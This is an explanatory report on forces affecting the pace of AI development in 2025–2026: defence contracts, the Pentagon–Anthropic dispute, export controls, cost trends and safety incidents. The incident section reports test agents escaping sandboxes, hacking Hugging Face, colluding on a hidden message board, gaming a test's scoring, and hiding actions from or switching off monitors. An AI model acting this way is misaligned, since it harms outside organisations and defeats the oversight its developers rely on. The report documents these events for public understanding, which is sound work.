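Even if a military is a small customer, it can ask an AI company for a different product. AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a bomb. These refusals protect the public, but they could hinder a military planner who has legitimate questions about explosives and targets.

Contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit show that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Whether OpenAI agreed is in dispute. Biddle reports that both sides signed a document on 6 February 2026 accepting an expanded contract with the same version number as the one containing the clause. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. OpenAI says that the clause came from an early draft, that it rejected the wording,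 and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document with the clause was the final version, but withdrew the statement a few hours later.

The papers are good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but they don't establish what it got. The clause concerned a special military version, so even if OpenAI had agreed to it, civilians would notice a difference only if the company found it cheaper to train one model for everyone and gave that model the military's preferences. There is no public evidence that this has happened. A model's refusals are also much easier to change than the reactor design that power companies inherited from the navy.

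OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, hours after the government moved to exclude Anthropic. It accepted the use of its models for all lawful purposes, but said that the agreement ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Critics objected that some of these limits only pointed to existing laws and policies, which the government can change or reinterpret. In July 2026, OpenAI published national security principles. These bind the company less than a contract does, because it can revise them on its own, but they give employees and customers grounds to complain if it breaks them.

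### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was the first of the leading AI companies to put its models on classified American networks. The company says the Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's main model, in March 2025 under a special usage policy for government. That September the Pentagon began to insist that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's claim that it then agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

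In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from the appeals court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

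The order cancelled a contract worth up to $200 million and also barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Contractors have to certify that they comply, according to Thubron, in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. Claude remains legal for their civilian work, but an engineering firm that does both might find it simpler to use another company's model for everything. The Pentagon's influence over AI sales therefore extends well beyond its own purchases.

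The Pentagon argues that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful missions the armed forces may carry out. It also feared that Anthropic might change Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon believed its contract allowed. This fear has some basis, because software companies regularly supply new versions of their products, while a missile maker can't easily alter a missile after delivery. Users also can't find a model's restrictions by reading its code.

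Anthropic argues that it stated its limits openly and that the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. Amodei has said that today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI can combine scattered public data about Americans into detailed profiles in ways that surveillance law didn't anticipate. The company also says that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety, and that it had no proper chance to respond before the Pentagon acted.

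The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached different results. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down the designation under the first law, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that she thought the law didn't describe a company enforcing its contract in good faith. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's free speech rights. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".

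The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under this law by two votes to one. The majority held that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it, whatever the supplier's motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think honest, open enforcement of contract restrictions was the kind of risk Congress meant.

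The majority reads the law very broadly. Every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so any of them could be a supply-chain risk once the Pentagon objected to a refusal. The ruling also requires evidence of a danger to national security, which limits the Pentagon's power somewhat, but courts seldom second-guess the military on that question. Henderson's reading leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and still protects a supplier that is open about its terms. It also better fits the rest of the law's wording, which is mostly about sabotage and data theft.

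Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Until the court grants a rehearing, the September ruling stands, and the ban applies to Pentagon work but not to the federal government as a whole.

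Anthropic has so far kept both limits, so the ban hasn't changed the version of Claude that civilians get. It may have had more effect on other companies. A start-up hoping for defence work now has a good reason to leave such limits out of its contracts, and nobody outside the company would hear about that decision.

### Emergency powers, export controls and secrets

During the argument in February, officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president make companies put government orders first. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential to national security. The government didn't carry out the second threat. The law clearly lets the government move its order to the front of a factory's queue, but nobody has tested whether it also lets the government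 make a company retrain a model to behave differently.

President Biden had already used the same law in a milder way. His executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about their most powerful new models and share the results of safety tests, without the government buying anything from them. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

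Export controls have probably affected the AI industry more than any defence contract. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, mainly because the chips could help the Chinese armed forces. When the government tightened the rules in April 2025, the chip designer Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on chips it had made for Chinese customers, more than five times the combined ceiling of the four AI contracts. Later that year the government allowed some sales again in return for a share of the revenue.

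The export controls also changed the direction of AI development in China, where companies worked more on running models with fewer or weaker chips and on developing Chinese-made alternatives. DeepSeek's efficient models are the best-known example, though the company also had commercial reasons to save money. Many of these methods then spread to other developers because DeepSeek published them.

Secrecy kept safety lessons from Soviet reactor operators, but secret work can also give civilians something they couldn't have made themselves. An AI company can't easily tell a student's question about nuclear physics from a bomb maker's, because the knowledge that would help is classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, worked with Anthropic on a program to distinguish the two. Anthropic said in August 2025 that the program sorted test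 conversations with 96% accuracy and that the company had begun using it on ordinary Claude conversations. The test was small and Anthropic reported its own result, but in this case a weapons agency influenced the civilian version by making it more cautious.

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would use military purchasing to enforce safety more generally. It covers companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. According to Vincent, these companies would have to report the theft of a model within 72 hours, and serious flaws or worrying behaviour within seven days. They would also have to describe their security measures, report past cases in which a model acted without instructions, and certify every 90 days that the information was still accurate.

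The companies sell much the same models to civilians, so the reports could reveal faults that affect civilian users too. However, the bill has not passed, and the Pentagon might keep the reports secret. The Pentagon's power to require them would also depend on how much a company wants to keep its contract, because the company could avoid the duty by giving up military work. OpenAI would lose very little revenue by doing so.

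### Britain, the European Union and China

British defence orders can't do much to change the leading AI models, though they may matter a great deal to a small British drone company. Britain's most important AI laboratory, DeepMind, belongs to Google, whose revenue is far larger than anything the Ministry of Defence could spend on the lab. The government's 2025 defence review promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web", which will use AI to connect sensors with weapons, and set aside a tenth of the equipment budget for new technologies. Some of this money goes to American suppliers such as Palantir, which won a contract worth about £240 million from the ministry in December 2025.

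The European Union spends even less through its common institutions. The European Defence Fund has about €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027, or roughly €1 billion a year for research on everything from warships to AI. National governments have larger budgets, and some European AI companies are small enough that a defence order could be a large share of their revenue. The French armed forces ministry agreed with the Paris company Mistral at the end of 2025 to use its models. The Financial Times put Mistral's annualised revenue at just over $400 million in February 2026. A contract worth $100 million a year, the most OpenAI can earn from its Pentagon award, would be nearly a quarter of that.

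This is closer to the position of the early chip makers, and it could give France real influence over Mistral's products. France wants models that it can run on its own computers without depending on an American supplier. Many European companies want the same, so military and civilian demand overlap. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, but a model that Mistral also sells to civilians still has to meet the Act's rules.

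China's share is the hardest to measure. Its official defence budget, about 1.78 trillion yuan in 2025, gives no figure for AI. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied 343 contracts and estimated that the Chinese armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate predates ChatGPT and leaves out secret purchases, so the true figure is probably much higher now. A later CSET study of 2,857 contract notices from 2023 and 2024 found that state-owned defence companies and research institutes still won the most work, but many newer private companies won contracts too.

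The Chinese state also spends heavily on the same technologies outside its defence budget. It set up a 344 billion yuan fund for semiconductors in 2024 and a 60 billion yuan fund for AI in early 2025. The state's total share of funding is therefore probably larger than in the United States, even if the armed forces buy little from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which mostly serve civilians. China's government also has less need to use funding to influence companies. A 2017 law requires them to help with intelligence work when asked, and a Chinese AI company that refused the army's terms could not expect a court to take its side, as a court in California did for Anthropic.

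## What have incidents and public opposition done to the pace of AI?

Safety incidents have affected the pace of general-purpose AI more visibly than defence contracts have. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic suspended some of their tests and training because models had escaped control or seemed capable of serious damage. OpenAI also held back a new model, and no government ordered any of these steps.

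### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running programs, without a person approving each step. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products and ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. They escaped the sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

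The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. They rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and some looked for answers on other companies' computers. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of an independent investigation. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. Many agents had concluded that the program would check how they reached an answer, but OpenAI's version didn't, so much of this effort was pointless.

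Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. Agents began leaving one another messages in May, and an internal team noticed later that month. But the managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating. They closed some gaps and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. As with the Soviet RBMK reactors, people in one part of the organisation had seen the problem, but those running the next test didn't understand it. At OpenAI, though, the cause seems to have been poor communication rather than a secrecy rule.

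OpenAI invited two outside groups to investigate: METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune 2026). Their account is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it does not show whether OpenAI should have stopped the models in May or June.

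### What the companies stopped

By 20 July OpenAI had already suspended its staff's access to a different model trained to work on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model had failed in new ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. The company later restored access with closer monitoring. It replayed some of the earlier failures and found that the new monitoring caught considerably more of them. OpenAI judged the failures that were still missed to be minor.

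The Hugging Face attack led to much wider stoppages. OpenAI at first stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models it planned to release. That pause lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

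After tests of GPT-6 Astra, then its next model, OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its own safety rules. It added that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

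On 30 July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

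In September, another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Also in September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it in internal tests.

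| Date in 2026 | Trigger | What stopped | Who decided | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | New kinds of failure in a model for long tasks | Staff access to the model | OpenAI | Unknown, since restored |
| From 19 July | Attack on Hugging Face | Cyber tests, and research work that could run code or reach the internet | OpenAI | Some work resumed quickly, some took weeks |
| By 18 August | Attack on Hugging Face and the warning about Astra | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | OpenAI | Two weeks |
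| Until 28 August | The same two events | The largest planned training run of this kind | OpenAI | Under six weeks if the hold began after the attack came to light |
| 7 August | Astra's possible hacking ability | Astra work that did not meet new security rules | OpenAI | Much of it still on hold on 18 August |
| By 31 August | Security failures in Anthropic's own tests | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Anthropic | Several weeks for the training environments |
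| 20 September | A research model's limited internet access | Training and internal use of the most capable models | OpenAI | 11 days |
| By 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its limits in tests | Its public release | OpenAI | Not released by 18 November |

OpenAI appears in the table far more often than Anthropic, and Google does not appear at all. The table can include only stoppages that companies chose to announce or that reporters uncovered, so these differences don't show that OpenAI's models are the most dangerous.

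OpenAI's restart did not mean it had solved the problem. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported more weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the two groups had not checked the fixes. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

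### Opposition outside the companies

Many Americans were uneasy about AI well before the attack. When the Pew Research Center asked in June 2025 whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more excited, more concerned, or equally both, half said more concerned, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% said more excited. In a Gallup poll that spring, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules.

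Gallup's wording is more useful here because it mentions pace. But respondents had to weigh slower development against safety and data security, which few people oppose, and the question didn't mention what they might lose from a delay. Both polls were taken a year before the Hugging Face attack, so they can't show whether the attack changed anyone's mind.

Unease has turned into organised opposition most clearly around data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local campaigns, counted $64 billion of American projects that were blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Only $18 billion of these were blocked. Even that figure may overstate the effect of opposition, because developers often announce projects they never build and can move others elsewhere.

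In August 2025, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents objected to its use of water and electricity. The developer kept the project outside the city limits and switched to a cooling system that uses much less water. Companies now offer similar concessions in advance. OpenAI says the 8-gigawatt project it has joined in southern Ohio will pay for its own energy and infrastructure, recirculate its cooling water and include a $40 million community fund. Local opposition has thus affected where companies build and what they promise residents, but the added cost is probably small compared with the cost of the computers.

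Some of the pressure to slow down comes from inside the industry. Employees of AI companies discussed the pace of AI in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up. Employees have some influence because good AI researchers are hard to replace, but there is no public sign that the letter by itself stopped any work.

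On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta says this made OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

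OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem. This is a weak defence, since a common fault can still be dangerous, but it raises the question of why California sued only OpenAI. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI has published so much about its own failures. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents used internally could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Anews' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta as saying that the attack was only one of 80 known incidents. If disclosing failures leads to lawsuits, other companies have a reason to publish less, and engineers elsewhere would have fewer failures to learn from.

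Having to repay profits may also be a mild penalty. The research model that led the attack was never for sale, so a court would struggle to determine what OpenAI earned from it. An order to change how the company tests its models could matter more. But a trial may take years, and by then the testing methods in dispute will probably be out of date.

California also has a financial reason not to slow the industry too much. An August report found that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

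At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT to children and vulnerable adults. Those cases could change how the chatbot talks to teenagers without affecting how fast the company trains its next model. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* also mentions advocacy groups that are suing to slow AI development and want AI companies to freeze their models.

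### Which measures bind anyone

In September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, confirmed that it was investigating the leading AI companies. Two days earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, which would mean that the disclosure did not prompt it.

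The White House accord, which is not enforceable in court, came between those two events, on 29 September. President Trump and six companies agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company to oversee safety (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

| Measure | Date | What it requires | Whom it binds |
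|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | 2026 | Nothing | Nobody |
| Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators | 12 September 2026 | Evaluators working inside the company | Anthropic, by its own choice |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an auditor and a board committee | Six companies, voluntarily |
| FTC investigation | Confirmed 30 September 2026 | Answers to any formal demand for information | The companies that receive one |
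| California's suit | 16 November 2026 | Nothing unless the state wins or OpenAI settles | OpenAI |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety plans and reports of the gravest incidents | Developers of the most powerful models |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Safety plans and incident reports | Developers of the most powerful models |

California's SB 53 is the only law in force that imposes general safety duties on developers. Those duties mainly concern disclosure, so a company can comply and still train models as fast as it likes. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which OpenAI would earn in about 13 minutes at its August run rate of $40 billion. The law mostly requires companies to report only incidents that involve death, injury or a greatly increased risk of catastrophe, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging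 Face attack.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor their models during training and testing, as well as after release. This would close a gap in the law, because the July attack happened during a test. It would also benefit OpenAI, which already does this monitoring and would like its competitors to bear the same cost.

A voluntary promise can later gain some legal force. Bonta argues, in part, that OpenAI deceived the public by making safety commitments it did not keep. A company that signed the White House accord and then ignored it could face the same argument, so the accord may matter more to a state attorney general than to the federal government that arranged it.

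### Looking for a slowdown

AI progress shows no visible slowdown on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score. The best score of any model has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

But an effect could easily be too small to see. If all progress had stopped for two weeks, the index would have gained about 0.6 points less than usual, and Epoch's own tables differ by 0.4 points on the score of a single older model. Progress also did not stop everywhere. The index follows the best model from any company, so if OpenAI pauses, a competitor's next model can still raise it.

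Longer delays could also go unnoticed in these figures. Suppose the July attack and the August warning together delayed Astra by six weeks, nearly the whole time between OpenAI's discovery of the attack and the model's release on 3 September. Without the delay, the same 17-point rise would have taken 50 weeks instead of 56, a rate of nearly 18 points a year. The delay would have slowed progress by about a tenth, and the measured rate would still look slightly faster than the earlier trend.

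A straight continuation of that trend may also be the wrong comparison. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published three months before the attack, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. If progress was speeding up, 16 points a year might be less than there would have been without the incidents, or it might equally be what would have happened anyway. The September pause came after Astra's release, so it can't have affected the figure.

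Better evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and let it interview staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. On benchmarks, the company had made as much progress in a year as in the previous two. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and thought much of it came from AI now helping with the research.

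This happened in the same year that Anthropic paused some of its training environments, so the pause can't have had a large effect on its overall progress. However, METR's estimate may apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, not to messier ones that are hard to define. METR's staff partly disagreed about the result, and Anthropic removed a good deal from the published version. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that a full account would help other companies go faster.

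METR's result looks hard to reconcile with Epoch's steady trend. This may be only because the two groups measure different things on different scales. But METR also saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released, whereas Epoch's figures here come from models that companies had already announced or sold. If companies develop models faster but wait longer to release them, the public index could stay on trend while the unreleased models get further ahead of it.

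### Delayed releases and delayed development

A company that postpones a release can keep improving the model and using it for its own research, so development may hardly slow. A pause in training affects development directly, although engineers can use the time for other work, such as preparing data or designing the next experiment.

The August warning about Astra delayed its release by at most 27 days, because OpenAI began supplying the model to selected customers on 3 September. GPT-6.1 Astra's release has been delayed longer. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements slow model releases. Because GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its limits, it is also riskier to use inside the company, so some of the delay may affect research as well as customers.

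Development at OpenAI slowed for a time. The two-week pause in August and the 11 days in September add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year. The real loss was probably smaller, since some work continued throughout and the first pause covered only one kind of training. But the table of stoppages leaves out the time engineers spent moving projects to more secure systems. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not published a total.

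The permanent safeguards could slow AI more than the pauses. OpenAI now uses other AI systems to watch its most capable models during reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools. It estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models being watched. If total computing is fixed, the company can do only about 83% as much of that work. A pause takes a few weeks out of one year, while monitoring requires the extra computing every year until someone finds a way to monitor with less. Progress should slow by less than 17%, because the overhead doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's computing, and progress also depends on ideas and data.

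### More work on security

The same spending is the best sign that the incidents changed the direction of AI development. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI gave priority to safety research when it moved its projects to more secure systems. It also had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its sandboxes.

The agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites depend on, and its developers released corrected versions. The agents also found ways to escape, which OpenAI then closed. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors.

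The size of the shift is much harder to estimate. Galasso and Luo could compare patents for safer scanners with patents for other medical devices, but nobody outside the AI companies has comparable figures for the staff, money or computing that went into security before and after July 2026. The companies might also have put more into security without the attack, because models were becoming better at hacking. OpenAI's rules already required stronger safeguards for a model like Astra, which had no part in the attack.

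The incidents may eventually influence how models are designed. OpenAI's monitoring depends partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. In July the agents often wrote that an action was probably unauthorised and then did it anyway. A company that relies on such text has a reason to prefer models that reason in readable language, even if another design would be faster or cheaper. OpenAI also found, in a research report that Bonta cites, that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, which gives it more reason to want readable reasoning. It has not announced any design choice of this kind, however, and its monitors also inspect models' internal activity.

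## Could cost slow general-purpose AI?

The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after July added to costs that were already rising fast. Reactors lost their customers when they became too expensive, and AI could too. But while the best current model keeps getting more expensive to build and run, it keeps getting cheaper to do what last year's models could do.

### The price of a given ability

AI companies charge businesses by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could match a given score on each of six tests between 2023 and early 2025. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 cost 12 cents per million and did much better on a set of PhD-level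 science questions.

The price per token can overstate how much cheaper AI has become, because newer models often use more tokens. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens to answer a question, so each answer costs 2 cents. A year later, another model gives equally good answers for 50 cents per million tokens, but it reasons at length and uses 8,000 tokens, so each answer costs 0.4 cents. The cost of an answer has fallen fivefold, while the price per token has fallen twentyfold.

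Epoch left reasoning models out of its figures for this reason. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, included them and measured the cost of running a whole test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. They attribute about a threefold fall each year to better methods, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Their estimate for programming is so uncertain that the cost may not have fallen.

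*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives a much lower estimate. In its index, the price per token of a given quality fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%. By comparison, a fivefold fall would be 80%. Much of the difference is probably because this index follows hundreds of models on sale, while Gundlach and colleagues concentrate on the best bargains. Even 40% a year is slightly faster than the fall in integrated-circuit prices in the 1960s, which was about 35% a year.

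### The cost of staying at the frontier

Companies that want the best available model have had to pay more each year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on a test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, though they had only five to seven record-setting models for each test. In the example above, a new record-holder might cost just $1 per million tokens but use 200,000 tokens on each of the hardest questions. Each answer would cost 20 cents, ten times the original 2 cents.

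Developers also need more computers to train such models and serve customers. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta invested $410 billion in 2025. After their first-quarter results in 2026, Tom's Hardware put their planned investment for the year at about $725 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how the plans changed.

| Company | Plan in January 2026 ($ billion) | Plan in July | Plan in October |
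|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | about 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Some of this money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. But the figures show no sign of a slowdown in 2026. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Bank of America thinks the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

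OpenAI has no older, profitable business to pay for its computers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026) describes a company presentation that the Financial Times had seen. OpenAI expected $840 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030, against $856 billion of spending on computing and $262 billion on everything else. The resulting $278 billion gap is smaller than the $305 billion it forecast in May.

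The gap depends heavily on the revenue forecast, in which annual revenue rises from $36 billion to $350 billion. If OpenAI earned 10% less than forecast and spent the same, it would need $362 billion in outside funding, or 30% more. Its spending has already exceeded one forecast. In December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that the company would use about 80% more cash in 2026 than it had planned, and another $40 billion in 2027.

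### Electricity, memory chips and construction

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, but data centres can't run without it. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. At a wholesale price of $60 per megawatt-hour, supplying one gigawatt continuously for a year costs about $530 million, or roughly 1% of the data centre's price. An owner could therefore pay twice as much for electricity without adding much to the total cost.

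Getting the electricity soon enough is harder. By the end of 2025 GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, had sold nearly all its production through 2028. Power stations on PJM, the grid that serves 13 American states and Washington, DC, earn a fee for promising to be available. The fee rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329 for 2026–27, and the grid's independent monitor mainly blamed data centres. Households pay part of that increase, so a shortage of power can also add to local opposition.

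AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and only three companies make most of it. One of them, SK Hynix, said in October 2025 that it had already sold all its memory output for 2026. Another, Micron, announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers so that it could supply larger customers. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario study from July, cites several quarters of rising memory prices. New factories take years to build, and memory makers have reason to expand cautiously because they have lost heavily in past gluts.

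Construction delays have already reduced spending a little. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion, or less than 3%, because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity. Microsoft will presumably spend the money later. The chip shortage may have been easing by December, since The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Buyers may have had enough chips, or may have lacked buildings with power to put them in.

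### Data centres and reactors

A company can change an AI model after release, often within days, and every customer gets the new version, but changing a reactor means cutting pipes and pouring concrete at each station. Complying with a new safety rule should therefore cost much less in AI, as long as the rule affects only the software. Data centres also open in stages, so the first building can earn money while crews work on the next, whereas a reactor earns nothing until it is complete.

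A finished data centre is expensive to leave idle for lack of power. Suppose an owner borrows $50 billion at 8% interest to build one, and it has no power for a year. The interest comes to $4 billion. If $35 billion went on chips that lose their value evenly over five years, the owner loses another $7 billion, so the delay costs 22% of the investment. For a reactor of the same price with a working life of 60 years, interest and lost value would come to only about 10%. The data centre's owner can avoid most of the loss by ordering the chips late and paying only $1.2 billion in interest on the other $15 billion. But when chips are scarce, a company that waits to order them may not get them.

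### What safety adds to the bill

Developers have published how much computing some individual safety measures add. OpenAI, for example, estimated that monitoring requires 20% more computing. In January 2025 Anthropic reported that filters to block questions about chemical and biological weapons added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer users. A year later it said that a new version added only about 1%. If other safety measures become cheaper in the same way, AI's safety costs won't keep rising as those of American reactors did.

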